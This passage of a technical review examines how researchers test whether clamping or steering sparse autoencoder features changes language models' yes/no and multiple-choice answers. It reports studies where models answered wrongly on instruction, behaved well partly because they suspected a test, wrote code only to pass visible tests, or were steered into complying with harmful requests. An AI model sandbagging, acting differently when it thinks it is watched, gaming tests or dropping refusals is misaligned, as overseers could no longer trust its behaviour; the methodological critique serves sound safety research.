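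The accuracies implied by the published recovery rates suggest a simpler explanation. Steering may have disrupted the instruction to answer wrongly without restoring any knowledge. The questions have four options, so a model that stopped avoiding the correct answers and guessed would score 25% and appear to recover 22% of its lost accuracy. The results for all three features are close to that level. The score also ignored invalid answers. A better control would have tested many random features, measuring both accuracy and how evenly the model spread its choices over the four options.

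### Controls in laboratory system cards

Anthropic has used random features as controls in safety tests of its own models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports tests on 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it said that it might be in a test. To find out whether this awareness explained its good behaviour, the researchers steered against ten SAE features and four dense vectors associated with fiction, testing or suspicion.

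Steering against some of the chosen SAE features raised the rate of misaligned actions to at most 8–9%. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same norm produced no misaligned actions. The random features also made the model mention being tested less often, but they reduced this less than the chosen features did, so part of that effect came from disturbance alone. The researchers also left out transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

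This is reasonable evidence that an arbitrary perturbation of that size does not cause misbehaviour, but weaker evidence about any single feature. With ten random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the 8–9% is the highest result among 14 chosen vectors. Anthropic did not scale the four dense vectors to the norm of the SAE features, so the random features are not an exact control for them.

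Anthropic's April 2026 system card describes a different kind of control, used on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The steering vectors were dense and came from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent was aware of being tested or monitored. The control vectors came from pairs with similar sentence structure but neutral content, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The controls had smaller effects on misaligned behaviour, or no statistically significant effect. Like sign randomisation, this design keeps the method of construction, but it uses new sentences, so the controls should retain less of the original direction. The white-box analysis in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 instead relies on a tool that describes activations in words.

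### SAEs with randomised parts

Drawing random features from the same SAE tests whether ranking the features works better than choosing them at random, but not whether the SAE learned anything useful, because both sets of features come from the same dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined whether SAEs learn anything useful by training some with parts kept at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions and another froze the encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

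On Gemma 2 2B, the randomised SAEs came close to ordinary ones on several standard measures. The best randomised SAE scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, on how accurately written descriptions predicted when features were active. On how well single features identified a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The measure closest to clamping tested editing facts, for example making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. The randomised SAEs scored 0.73 on this test and the ordinary ones 0.72.

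That near-tie depends on the soft-frozen version. SAEs with fully frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.63. A cosine of 0.8 also leaves room for learning, because a direction can keep that cosine and still have a component of 0.6 at right angles to its starting point that training can set freely. Since a random starting direction is nearly unrelated to any given concept, that component could be enough to make the feature useful. The fully frozen results are therefore the better estimate of what random directions can do, and they suggest that learned directions help with editing, though less than one might expect.

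The editing test may also favour random dictionaries. It trains a mask to select which features to change, and with about 74,000 directions to choose from, the mask can approximate many different edits. Clamping a few top-ranked features allows less freedom, so the gap between trained and random dictionaries could be wider with that method. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs fail.

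For a yes/no decision, a tester could repeat the whole procedure with a frozen-decoder SAE of the same size and sparsity, ranking its features on the same prompts and clamping the top ones at matched KL. If clamping them flipped as many answers as clamping the trained SAE's top features, that would be evidence that the ranking can find influential directions, but not that the trained SAE had found the model's own concepts. Clamping random features from the trained SAE can't test for this, no matter how many the tester draws.

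## Telling a changed answer from a broken model

Random controls show whether the chosen features change the output more than arbitrary ones do, but not whether the model is still answering the question. A clamp that turns some "No" answers into "Yes" may turn others into repeated words or fragments. If the scoring counts those as flips, the chosen features can score higher than every random set just because they break the model more often. This can happen even when the random features get a push of the same size, as the joint steering of Gemma showed. Testers also need to measure whether the output is coherent, that is, still a well-formed response to the prompt.

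### One set of outputs, four flip rates

In a constructed example, a model answers "No" to all 200 prompts. When a tester clamps the chosen features, the model answers "Yes" to 60 prompts and "No" to 80, and produces gibberish on the other 60. When the tester clamps random features instead, the model answers "Yes" to 10 and "No" to 180, and produces gibberish on 10. The flip rate depends on whether the tester counts gibberish as a flip, counts it as a non-flip or excludes it.

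| Scoring rule | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish counts as a change | 120/200 = 60% | 20/200 = 10% |
| A forced choice splits gibberish evenly | 90/200 = 45% | 15/200 = 7.5% |
| Gibberish is left out | 60/140 = 43% | 10/190 = 5% |
| Only valid flips count, over all prompts | 60/200 = 30% | 10/200 = 5% |

Any study that counts every change in the output uses the definition in the top row, intentionally or not. Harshavardhan's test of rival features used such a definition. A forced choice compares only the logits of "Yes" and "No", so it assigns each gibberish output to one of them. The even split is an assumption. If the disturbance favoured "Yes", all 60 could be counted as "Yes" and the rate would again be 60%.

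The strict rate in the bottom row is still higher for the chosen features than for random ones, but by 25 percentage points instead of the 50 in the top row. The strict rate may understate how many decisions the features can influence, since some of the 60 broken prompts might have produced a coherent, changed answer at a lower strength. It is the right rate for judging clamping as a control method, because someone who wants a "Yes" can't use incoherent output. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

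### Why leaving out broken outputs biases the rate

Leaving out the gibberish looks neutral, but it assumes that the 60 broken prompts would have flipped at the same 43% rate as the others. This is unlikely if some kinds of prompt break more easily. Suppose that half of the 200 prompts were close decisions and half were firm ones:

| Prompts | "Yes" | "No" | Gibberish | Flip rate among valid answers |
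|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 close | 50 | 40 | 10 | 56% |
| 100 firm | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |

The totals are the same as before, but 90 of the 140 valid answers now come from close decisions, which flip easily, so the overall rate of 43% is too high for the original mix of prompts. Giving both groups their original weight lowers it to 38%. This figure still depends on the assumption that the 50 firm prompts that gave valid answers are like the 50 that gave incoherent output.

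Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found this kind of bias in a real benchmark, BBQ, which measures social bias and which Anthropic also used. They removed a dense direction associated with stereotypes from the activations of several models. BBQ lets the model answer "unknown", and in one evaluation of 1,500 questions whose context settles the answer, 20.8% of the answers flipped to "unknown", which is wrong for those questions.

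On questions whose context does not settle the answer, BBQ's score is the product of two quantities:

score = share of questions answered × preference for stereotyped answers

The bias score can therefore improve just because the model answers less often. For questions about religion, steering Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the score slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, while the share of questions answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing the score by the share answered gives the preference among answered questions, which rose from 0.09 to 0.15. The model was more biased when it answered, even though the published score would show a slight improvement.

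Steering can change which questions the model answers, so Li and colleagues reweight the results by question template, as the example above does with close and firm prompts. This removed more than half of an apparent worsening in the preference score. The size of the problem varies by model. On Llama 3.2 3B, the share of questions answered hardly changed, and steering did reduce the preference itself. On Qwen, a random-direction control would not have revealed the problem, because a random direction of the same length left the answers almost unchanged.

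Leaving out failures can also make a stronger clamp look better. Suppose the tester in the first example raises the strength and gets 20 "Yes", 10 "No" and 170 gibberish. The rate among valid answers rises from 43% to 67%, while the strict rate falls from 30% to 10%. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report rates among coherent replies only and accept settings at which as few as 5% of replies are coherent. At 5% coherence, a 40% rate among coherent replies would be 2% of all trials. This method suits their study, which asks what can be learned about the model from coherent replies, but it would not suit a claim that steering controls the answer.

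### A comparison that always returns an answer

Many forced-choice tests convert the two logits into a share that ignores every other token. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, for example, scores dense steering on seven behaviours in this way:

share of "Yes" = e^logit(Yes) / (e^logit(Yes) + e^logit(No))

Suppose the two answers together start with 99% of the probability, and a clamp lowers both of their logits by 8 relative to every other token. The margin between the answers and each one's share of their combined probability stay the same, but that combined probability falls to about 3%.

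The blog post *Introspection or confusion?*, on small open models, presents this stability as an advantage because the margin can still be measured when the model outputs garbage. That is reasonable for studying how a disturbance affects the model's leaning, but not for counting flips.

Testing the model's general ability helps only partly. Raj accepts a steering strength only if accuracy on three benchmarks falls by no more than a set limit, such as 3 percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so, like a forced yes/no choice, they can miss incoherent output. Settings that met the limit could still damage other abilities, and the steering effects carried over unevenly to free writing.

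### How a disturbance pushes answers across zero

A disturbance can also flip answers that stay readable, without affecting the decision in any specific way. It may do this by weakening the model's preferences, shrinking large margins towards zero. Shrinkage alone cannot change an answer. If a margin of −4 shrinks by 80%, it becomes −0.8, which is still "No", but a much smaller push can now change it to "Yes". If the disturbance also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of crossing zero is 21% from −0.8, compared with 0.003% from −4. A margin that started at −1 would shrink to −0.2 and cross 42% of the time.

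The most direct measurements come from introspection experiments like the earlier one on Gemma 3 27B, in which researchers inject a dense vector for a concept and ask whether the model detects it. To check whether a "Yes" reflects detection, they inject the same vectors and ask unrelated questions whose answer is clearly "No". These experiments show how disturbing the activations can affect yes/no answers, although they don't clamp SAE features.

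In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected ten concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at eight layers and five strengths. With the strongest injection at the first layer, the margin for "Yes" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the apparent detection was a general shift towards "Yes".

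Hahami and colleagues' results also show how a scoring rule can create an effect. They first counted a detection whenever the margin rose above its value without injection, which gave an accuracy of 97.3% at that setting. But the margin had started at −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 left it at −0.77 on average, still on the side of "No". Injections from the eighth layer onwards instead lowered the margin on average for both kinds of question. This moved it further from zero, so shrinkage does not explain every result.

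*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post covering 14 open models, found clearer signs of shrinkage. The further a question's margin was from zero before the injection, the more the injection moved it toward zero. Figures for a 32-billion-parameter model in *The Logit Experiment*, an earlier analysis by the same author, fit this pattern. The detection question started at −2.4 and rose by 0.72, or 30% of the distance to zero, while the factual questions averaged −8.9 and rose by 3.55, or 40% of the distance. On the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the shift on factual questions accounted for 80% and 88% of the variation in the shift on the detection question.

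Counting answers would have hidden most of this. After a rise of 3.55, the average factual margin was still about −5.4, and at that margin the model would choose "Yes" over "No" only 0.5% of the time. This may partly explain why other studies find that steering hardly affects unrelated questions. In Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), injections into Claude Opus 4.1 did not raise the rate of "Yes" answers on such questions. At high strengths, the replies became incoherent and were neither "Yes" nor "No".

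Lederman and Mahowald asked two much larger open models 20 simple questions each. Qwen3 235B normally answered "No" to 18 of them and "Yes" to the other two. Under injection, it answered "Yes" less than 3% of the time to 17 of the 18 "No" questions, and 22.7% of the time to the remaining one, which asked whether it had a special interest in fruits. Its "Yes" rate on the other two questions fell to 54.0% and 51.5%. One would expect this pattern if the disturbance made the model less certain, although some of the replies other than "Yes" may have been garbled rather than "No".

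The wording of the control questions strongly affected the results. In one false question framed like the injection experiment, the researchers told Qwen that on half the trials they could give it the sensation of having hands. At one setting, it reported having hands 29% of the time. At the same setting, it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Plain factual questions would not have revealed this tendency to agree with false claims.

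*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of control question on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Injection changed the probability of "Yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers. On opinion questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, the change reached 8.0 points. On factual questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it reached 25.8 points.

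The same shift in margin changes the probability of "Yes" much more when the model starts near even odds. If an injection raises every margin between the "Yes" and "No" logits by 2, a question that starts at −10 goes from a 0.005% chance of "Yes" to 0.03%, while one that starts at −1 goes from 27% to 73%. Stable answers to obvious questions therefore don't show that a disturbance would leave close decisions unchanged. The control questions need starting margins similar to those of the questions under test.

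But disturbance doesn't explain all of these results. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the steering vector before asking the detection question, and the probability of "Yes" still rose by up to 39.1 points. Random noise of the same size produced almost no increase. One reader of *Introspection or confusion?* repeated its test on Gemma 2 models and found that some concepts shifted answers to both kinds of question, while others mainly shifted answers to the detection question.

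*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds evidence against a simple bias towards "Yes". For 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model often detected, steering in either direction along the difference between the two concepts' vectors produced reports of an injected thought. A vector that merely favoured "Yes" should favour "No" when reversed. The study also shows why the rate of such reports should be measured without steering. Gemma's base model, before any training as an assistant, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one.

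### Checks on the answer

The easiest check is to add up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", including their spelling variants, and reject any answer for which the total falls below a preset limit. The total without clamping provides a reference, because some models often open with another word, such as "The". But a model that answers "Yes" to every question would pass this check, as well as Tiwari and colleagues' check for the two permitted words.

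Letting the model write freely shows whether its forced choice matches what it would write. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for a choice between short-term and long-term thinking. The researchers applied the steering vector in both directions on 13 open-ended prompts and had the model write up to 90 tokens per reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the replies from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term. Nobody compared these scores with human ratings, so they are only a rough measure. They also don't measure coherence, which needs a separate score.

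A tester can check whether a clamp merely favours the word "Yes" by asking whether a statement is true and then whether it is false. If the clamp raises "Yes" on both questions, it has made the word more likely without changing the model's judgement of the statement. *Introspection or entropy?* applied this test to unrelated facts by replacing questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" with "Is the Earth round?". Several models moved towards "Yes" on the original questions and towards "No" on the reversed ones, as expected from shrinkage, but Gemma 1B and Mistral 123B moved towards "Yes" on the reversed questions too.

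Reversing the wording can't by itself distinguish a changed judgement from shrinkage, because both move the margins of the two versions in opposite directions. Unrelated questions with known answers help tell them apart. The table gives the expected change in the margin for a statement that the model initially labels false.

| Effect of the clamp | "Is it true?" (starts at "No") | "Is it false?" (starts at "Yes") | Unrelated question (starts at "No") |
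|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the word "Yes" | Towards "Yes" | Towards "Yes" | Towards "Yes" |
| Shrinks all margins | Towards "Yes" | Towards "No" | Towards "Yes" |
| Changes this judgement | Towards "Yes" | Towards "No" | Little change |

Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that the unrelated questions should be similar in format to the test questions. When a clamp has several of these effects at once, the tester should subtract the average shift on the unrelated questions from the shift on the test questions, provided that both sets had similar margins before the clamp.

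Researchers should also count flips in each direction separately. Suppose that a model starts with 100 "No" and 100 "Yes" answers, and a clamp meant to push answers toward "Yes" flips 50 of them, for an overall flip rate of 25%. If 45 go from "No" to "Yes" and 5 go the other way, the clamp has the intended effect or at least favours the intended word. If 25 go each way, it has probably just made the model less certain.

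Even a vector with a clear intended direction can have different effects on different questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a fixed vector on Gemma 3 4B that was supposed to favour correct answers. Instead, it favoured whichever answer already had more probability, right or wrong, which is the opposite of shrinkage. A test made up mostly of questions that the model gets right would have made the vector look like a reliable way to improve accuracy. Evaluations should therefore break down results by starting answer and, with enough questions, by starting margin.

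### The matched coherence-gated evaluation

A coherence gate counts an effect only if the output passes a coherence check. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), who also developed SteerCheck, combine such a gate with a second judge and comparisons at equal disturbance in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They measured how often ablating SAE features or steering densely made a model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses.

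An output counts as a success only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labels it unsafe and an automatic check finds it coherent. The coherence check measures the text's length, word variety, proportion of letters and repetition. Luo and colleagues calculate the success rate over all prompts, as in the strict rule above, so gibberish counts as a failure. On Gemma 2 9B, the strongest SAE setting left only 31% of outputs coherent and had a success rate of 9%. A weaker setting kept all outputs coherent and had a success rate of 22%. Without the coherence check, broken outputs that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe would have raised the strongest setting's success rate.

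One person then read 101 outputs to check the gate. All 30 sampled outputs that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe but the gate had rejected were degenerate text. This suggests that the gate discards few real successes, although 30 out of 30 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. Of 30 SAE outputs that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe and the gate had accepted, 25 complied with the harmful request and five did not. The annotator was not blinded, and no second person checked the labels.

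Luo and colleagues also used a second judge, the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether a reply carries out the request. The table shows success rates after the coherence gate. Kappa measures how much the two judges agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model and intervention | Llama Guard | HarmBench | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE ablation | 47.7% | 0.8% | 0.01 |
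| Gemma 2 2B, dense steering | 42.3% | 36.3% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE ablation | 35.5% | 34.7% | 0.38 |

On the 2B model, SAE ablation worked slightly better than dense steering according to Llama Guard, but hardly worked at all according to HarmBench. The outputs had passed the coherence gate, so they looked like ordinary text by its measures, but they seldom carried out the request. The prompts are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the two judges' rates were similar on Llama with prompts from the same source. SAE ablation also badly damaged the 2B model, whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 44 to 50 percentage points lower than with dense steering at a similar disturbance.

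The matched comparison on Gemma 2 9B shows that a fair test needs more than a gate. Luo and colleagues measured disturbance as the size of the change to each token's activation, relative to the size of the activation itself. At equal total disturbance, SAE ablation in one layer had a success rate 7 to 10 points higher than dense steering across all layers. But dense steering divided its disturbance among all the layers, so the change at any one layer was small. They therefore repeated the comparison with dense steering in the same layer as the SAE.

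| Relative disturbance | SAE, Llama Guard | Dense, Llama Guard | SAE, HarmBench | Dense, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% | 17.0% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| 0.20 | 16.3% | 22.1% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| 0.31 | 20.9% | 49.6% | 14.5% | 38.2% |

In the same-layer comparison, dense steering did better at every level and with both judges, with by far the largest margin at the highest level. All outputs were coherent, so the gate did not cause the reversal. The SAE's apparent advantage came from the choice of baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, SAE ablation also beat dense steering across all layers, by a wider margin, but Luo and colleagues did not run the same-layer comparison on those models.

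In their random-feature control, ablating 1,600 random features in Gemma 2 9B left 99% of outputs coherent. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU fell only slightly, from 69.2% to 68.1%, but accuracy on the math word problems of GSM8K fell from 70.0% to 38.3%. A model can therefore keep writing coherent text and answering multiple-choice questions about as well as before while losing much of its ability to work through a problem.

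### Fluent answers that are wrong

An intervention can pass both a random control and a coherence gate and still do the opposite of what its designer wants. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, an abstract on the ICML website, describes such a case. The intervention used SAE features to try to improve calibration in Qwen3.6 27B, so that the model would answer questions about things it knows and decline those about things it doesn't.

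Vicentino started with a feature that, like those in *Do I Know This Entity?*, responds differently to known and unknown entities. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. Steering with this feature alone did not change when the model declined to answer. Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was larger than that of ablating random sets of 200 by 4 to 8 standard deviations of the random results, which would normally be strong evidence that the features matter.

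The ablation did have an effect, but not the intended one. It made the model invent more answers. When Vicentino had Claude grade the answers about known entities, the share of wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%. Replies that were neither fell from 30% to 23%, so the model did give a definite answer more often. A test that counted only how often the model answered would have scored this as an improvement.

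A coherence gate would not have caught the problem, because a confident false answer can be well formed. The comparison with random sets didn't reveal it either; only checking the answers against the facts did. The size of the harm is less certain, because the model had little accuracy to lose. Before the ablation, it was correct only 8% of the time on entities it supposedly knew, which suggests that the questions were hard or the grading was strict.

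In a yes/no test, this check means recording whether each new answer is correct. Suppose a clamp flips 35 of 200 answers, all of them readable. If 30 go from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the model has gained a net 25 correct answers. If the numbers are reversed, it has lost 25. The strict flip rate is 17.5% in both cases.

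## What tests on actual decisions found

Few published studies have clamped SAE features and counted how many binary decisions changed. In the most complete one, Tiwari and colleagues ablated features in Gemma 2 9B while the model judged statements true or false. Other studies cover multiple-choice questions, chest X-rays, advice on local customs, a cooperation game and a model's claims about its own experience. Their measures of success differ, and the one that controlled a decision most smoothly did not use SAE features.

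### Sixteen features in a true/false task

The statements were about cities, Spanish translations, inventors, animal classes, chemical symbols and general facts, and each group had an affirmative and a negated version. Tiwari and colleagues prompted the model to answer incorrectly and subtracted the chosen features' contributions from the activation at layer 20, about halfway through the network.

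Feature selection started from an existing truth probe, a single direction in the layer's activations. Given one true and one false statement, the probe scores the true one higher 98% of the time. One method ranked features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe, and another ranked them using the gradient of the decision margin. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. A third method looked for a small set of features that together reproduce the probe's score, which takes into account how active each feature is.

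The table shows the effect of ablating 16 features chosen by each method, averaged over five runs of 600 statements. Every output was still "True" or "False".

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both probe alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
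| Probe alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Neither probe alignment nor gradient takes into account whether a feature is active. This probably explains why each did poorly alone and why the method that included activation did best. The study did not test attribution, the obvious ranking to add.

The random features are a weak control for a similar reason. Ablating them left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged, so most of them were probably inactive. The 16 features most aligned with the probe make a better comparison. Ablating them removed 13.9% of the activation's length but flipped only half as many answers as ablating the features that ranked high on both scores, which removed 5.7%. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain that difference. Tiwari and colleagues do not report how much of the activation's length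 was removed by ablating the best-performing set. The method that selected that set favours strongly active features, so part of its lead may come from a larger disturbance.

Using both scores had a smaller advantage on new statements. The researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating 28 features that ranked high on both scores flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1.0% for random features.

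Removing the probe's entire direction from the activation flipped 18.1% of answers, hardly more than the best 16 features did. The SAE therefore seems to capture most of what this direction contributes to the decision. But most answers still stayed the same, so the model either used other information or started with margins too large for the removal to overcome.

The flip rate also depended heavily on the subject. In a separate run with 70 statements from each of the twelve groups, ablating the features that ranked high on both scores flipped 24.3% of answers about translations and 18.6% of those about inventors. It flipped no answers about animal classes, and none for the negated statements about inventors. Four groups accounted for 49 of the 68 flips. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the starting margins were larger in the groups that didn't change. If so, a different mix of statements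 could give a very different overall rate.

### Control of the answer or a bias towards one word

Across 800 statements, ablating the 16 features that ranked high on both scores flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the features cause the answer, because a random disturbance should flip answers both ways.

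The model's starting answers weaken this argument, because it had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation. If "True" and "False" answers had been equally likely to flip, the 90 flips would have split into about 80 and 10. The ablation flipped 12.1% of "True" answers and 4.4% of "False" answers, so there was a real lean towards "False", but much of the imbalance comes from the starting answers.

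Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The prompt asked for wrong answers, so the model became slightly more obedient rather than more truthful. The published totals imply that 74 answers flipped from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right, and that at least 70 of the 86 changes from "True" to "False" were on true statements.

This pattern has two plausible explanations. The features may carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them would mostly affect answers to true statements. Or they may make the model more likely to answer "True" whatever the statement. A model told to lie might already be close to answering "False" to true statements, so if removing the features pushed all answers towards "False", those answers would flip first. Asking the model whether each statement is false, or repeating the test with an instruction to answer truthfully, would help distinguish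 these explanations.

A one-way shift is still an influence on the decision, and the comparison with the probe-aligned features suggests that it is fairly specific. But it gives a user little control, because ablating these features helps only someone who wants more "False" answers, whether or not they are correct. To show control in both directions, the experimenters would also have had to raise the same features and get more "True" answers.

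The coherence check was also narrow, since it required only that the answer be one of the two permitted words. The model wrote nothing else, so the test can't show whether it could still explain its answer or whether the explanation would have agreed with it. The KL divergence is somewhat more informative. It averaged 0.11 for the features that ranked high on both scores, so the ablation left most of the next-token distribution intact. However, a divergence of that size can still flip a decision, as in the earlier 70–30 example.

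### When more features flip fewer answers

Tiwari and colleagues also ablated larger sets of features that ranked high on both scores. The flip rate rose from 13% with 16 features to 27% with 54 and 31% with 96. It fell to 10% when they ablated all 126.

The average margin followed the same path, falling from 2.28 in favour of "True" to 0.10 with 96 features removed, then rising to 1.87 with 126 removed. The last 30 features seem to have been pushing towards "False", so removing them undid most of the earlier shift. The appendix labels this the probe's margin, but the discussion treats it as the model's confidence in its answer.

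The ranking could not have revealed this, because both of its scores ignore sign and so put features that support "True" in the same list as features that support "False". The first 96 features lowered the average margin by 2.18, or about 0.02 each, while the last 30 raised it by 1.77, or about 0.06 each. Interactions between features could account for some of this, but the low-ranked features clearly mattered. This suggests that the features responsible for the effect are not concentrated near the top, contrary to what Tiwari and colleagues conclude. A tester who wants to push an answer in one direction should rank features by a signed score and ablate only those that push the other way.

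The fall at 126 features does not look like a breakdown of the model, because the average absolute margin stayed between 1.7 and 2.8 throughout. If the ablation had merely made the model uncertain, the margins would have shrunk towards zero. The 31% rate at 96 features is the highest point on the curve, so a tester who picked 96 features for that reason would still need new statements to confirm the rate.

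The method can fail before any feature is ablated, because the SAE may miss the relevant signal. Tiwari and colleagues applied the method to a probe on Qwen3 8B that distinguishes correct code from code written only to pass the visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved 26% of the probe's margin, with the other 74% in the error term. Ablating 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it read the reconstruction, but 2.1% when it read the model's real activations. The experiment measured the probe's predictions, not the model's decisions. Still, a tester should check that the SAE captures the signal before concluding anything from a decision that doesn't flip.

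### Single features in multiple-choice questions

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* tested many more questions and found much smaller effects. It covered eight datasets and two small models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B. The decision margin was the correct letter's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong letters.

The researchers first excluded features that mainly tracked the format of the questions, such as the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template or the order of the options. Only 2,205 of 81,304 candidates passed this and the other eligibility checks, and further ranking reduced them to 55. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, on up to ten test prompts where it was especially active. They set it to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. The controls were random features that were also active on the test prompts,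 a stricter comparison than features drawn from the whole dictionary.

| Where the intervention applied | Average size of margin change, selected | Average size of margin change, random | Wrong answers corrected, selected | Wrong answers corrected, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Final token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.159% | 0.347% |

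Intervening on the selected features at the question and options corrected wrong answers about three times as often as intervening on random ones, a difference of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26). But these rates count every intervention separately, so a single feature-prompt pair could contribute up to five corrections. The selected features' 35 corrections came from 14 pairs, and the random features' 8 corrections came from 8 pairs. Those are 0.17% and 0.14% of all pairs tested, so the selected features' higher rate came mostly from correcting the same pairs under several interventions.

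The selected features also did as much harm as good, turning a right answer into a wrong one in 16 pairs and correcting a wrong answer in 14.

At the final token, where the model is about to choose a letter, random features moved the margin more than the selected ones. The screening may have contributed by removing features tied to letters and formatting, which are likely to affect the choice of letter. The researchers also tested features chosen by an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. Over 95% of these would have failed the screening. They moved the margin by an average of 1.76, about seven times as much as random features, but corrected 0.33% of wrong answers, no better than the rate for random features. Their average effect was to move the margin away from the correct answer.

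Flips were rare partly because the models were usually confident when they were wrong. In more than 90% of wrong answers, the model gave the wrong letter it preferred at least 70% of the probability. The correct letter therefore trailed by at least 0.85 in logits, more than four times the average change from a selected feature. Single-feature interventions of this size could flip only the closest decisions. Clamping many features together might flip more, but the audit did not test this.

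The effects were also hard to predict. Raising a selected feature by four standard deviations instead of one increased the average change in the margin from 0.164 to 0.268, but the change grew steadily in only 51.8% of feature-prompt pairs. When the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the answers, the selected features were not clearly more consistent than random ones in the direction they moved the margin. Someone using such a feature to correct errors would therefore not know whether it would help or hurt on another version of the same question.

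### A feature for formal wording in chest X-ray questions

Clamping had a more useful effect in a test of consistency. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied yes/no answers from MedGemma 4B, a medical model that reads images and text. The model sometimes gave opposite answers to two wordings of the same question about the same chest X-ray, which the paper calls a flip. A successful clamp here reduces the flip rate.

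The researchers collected 158 clear flips and compared the SAE activations for the two wordings at layer 17, the middle of the network. Feature 3818 was often among the features that differed most. Its activation was around 300 for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of X?" and below 50 for casual ones such as "Can you see X?". The model tended to answer "No" to the formal versions and "Yes" to the casual ones.

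The researchers tested whether the feature caused the difference by setting its activation on the second wording to its value on the first. This recovered 45% of the lost margin on average and restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. In cases where the model had answered consistently, the same intervention moved the margin by only 0.03.

They then clamped the feature to zero on every question. On 4,407 questions about X-rays from a Boston hospital, the flip rate fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. On X-rays from a hospital in Spain, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8% and accuracy from 69.1% to 67.6%. The effect carried over to the second set of images, but most of the inconsistency remained in both.

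The control was a single feature, 11042, which had a similar average activation (289 against 302) but did not predict flips. Clamping it to zero gave a flip rate of 15.4%. Matching the activation avoids the problem of ablating inactive features, but one control feature can't show how often an arbitrary active feature would reduce flips. Clamping five other features that predicted flips reduced the rate only to 14.1%. However, feature 3818 was not unique. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that each of the five features whose activation changed most between wordings cut the flip rate by 18% to 31%, with 3818 the most effective of the five.

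A lower flip rate can also come from a bias towards one answer, since a model that always answers "Yes" never contradicts itself. Clamping the feature to zero imitates casual wording, which tends to produce "Yes". Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure changes in false positives and false negatives, so some of the drop in the flip rate could come from additional "Yes" answers. Replacing the X-ray with another patient's changed 32.4% of answers with the clamp and 30.8% without it, so the model still used the image, which counts against a complete collapse into one answer.

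The study excluded answers that could not be parsed as "Yes" or "No", which made up 3.2% of this model's answers on the Boston images before clamping. If clamping made more answers vague, excluding them could by itself lower the flip rate. Counting the excluded answers with and without the clamp would show whether this happened.

### A feature that predicts advice but hardly changes it

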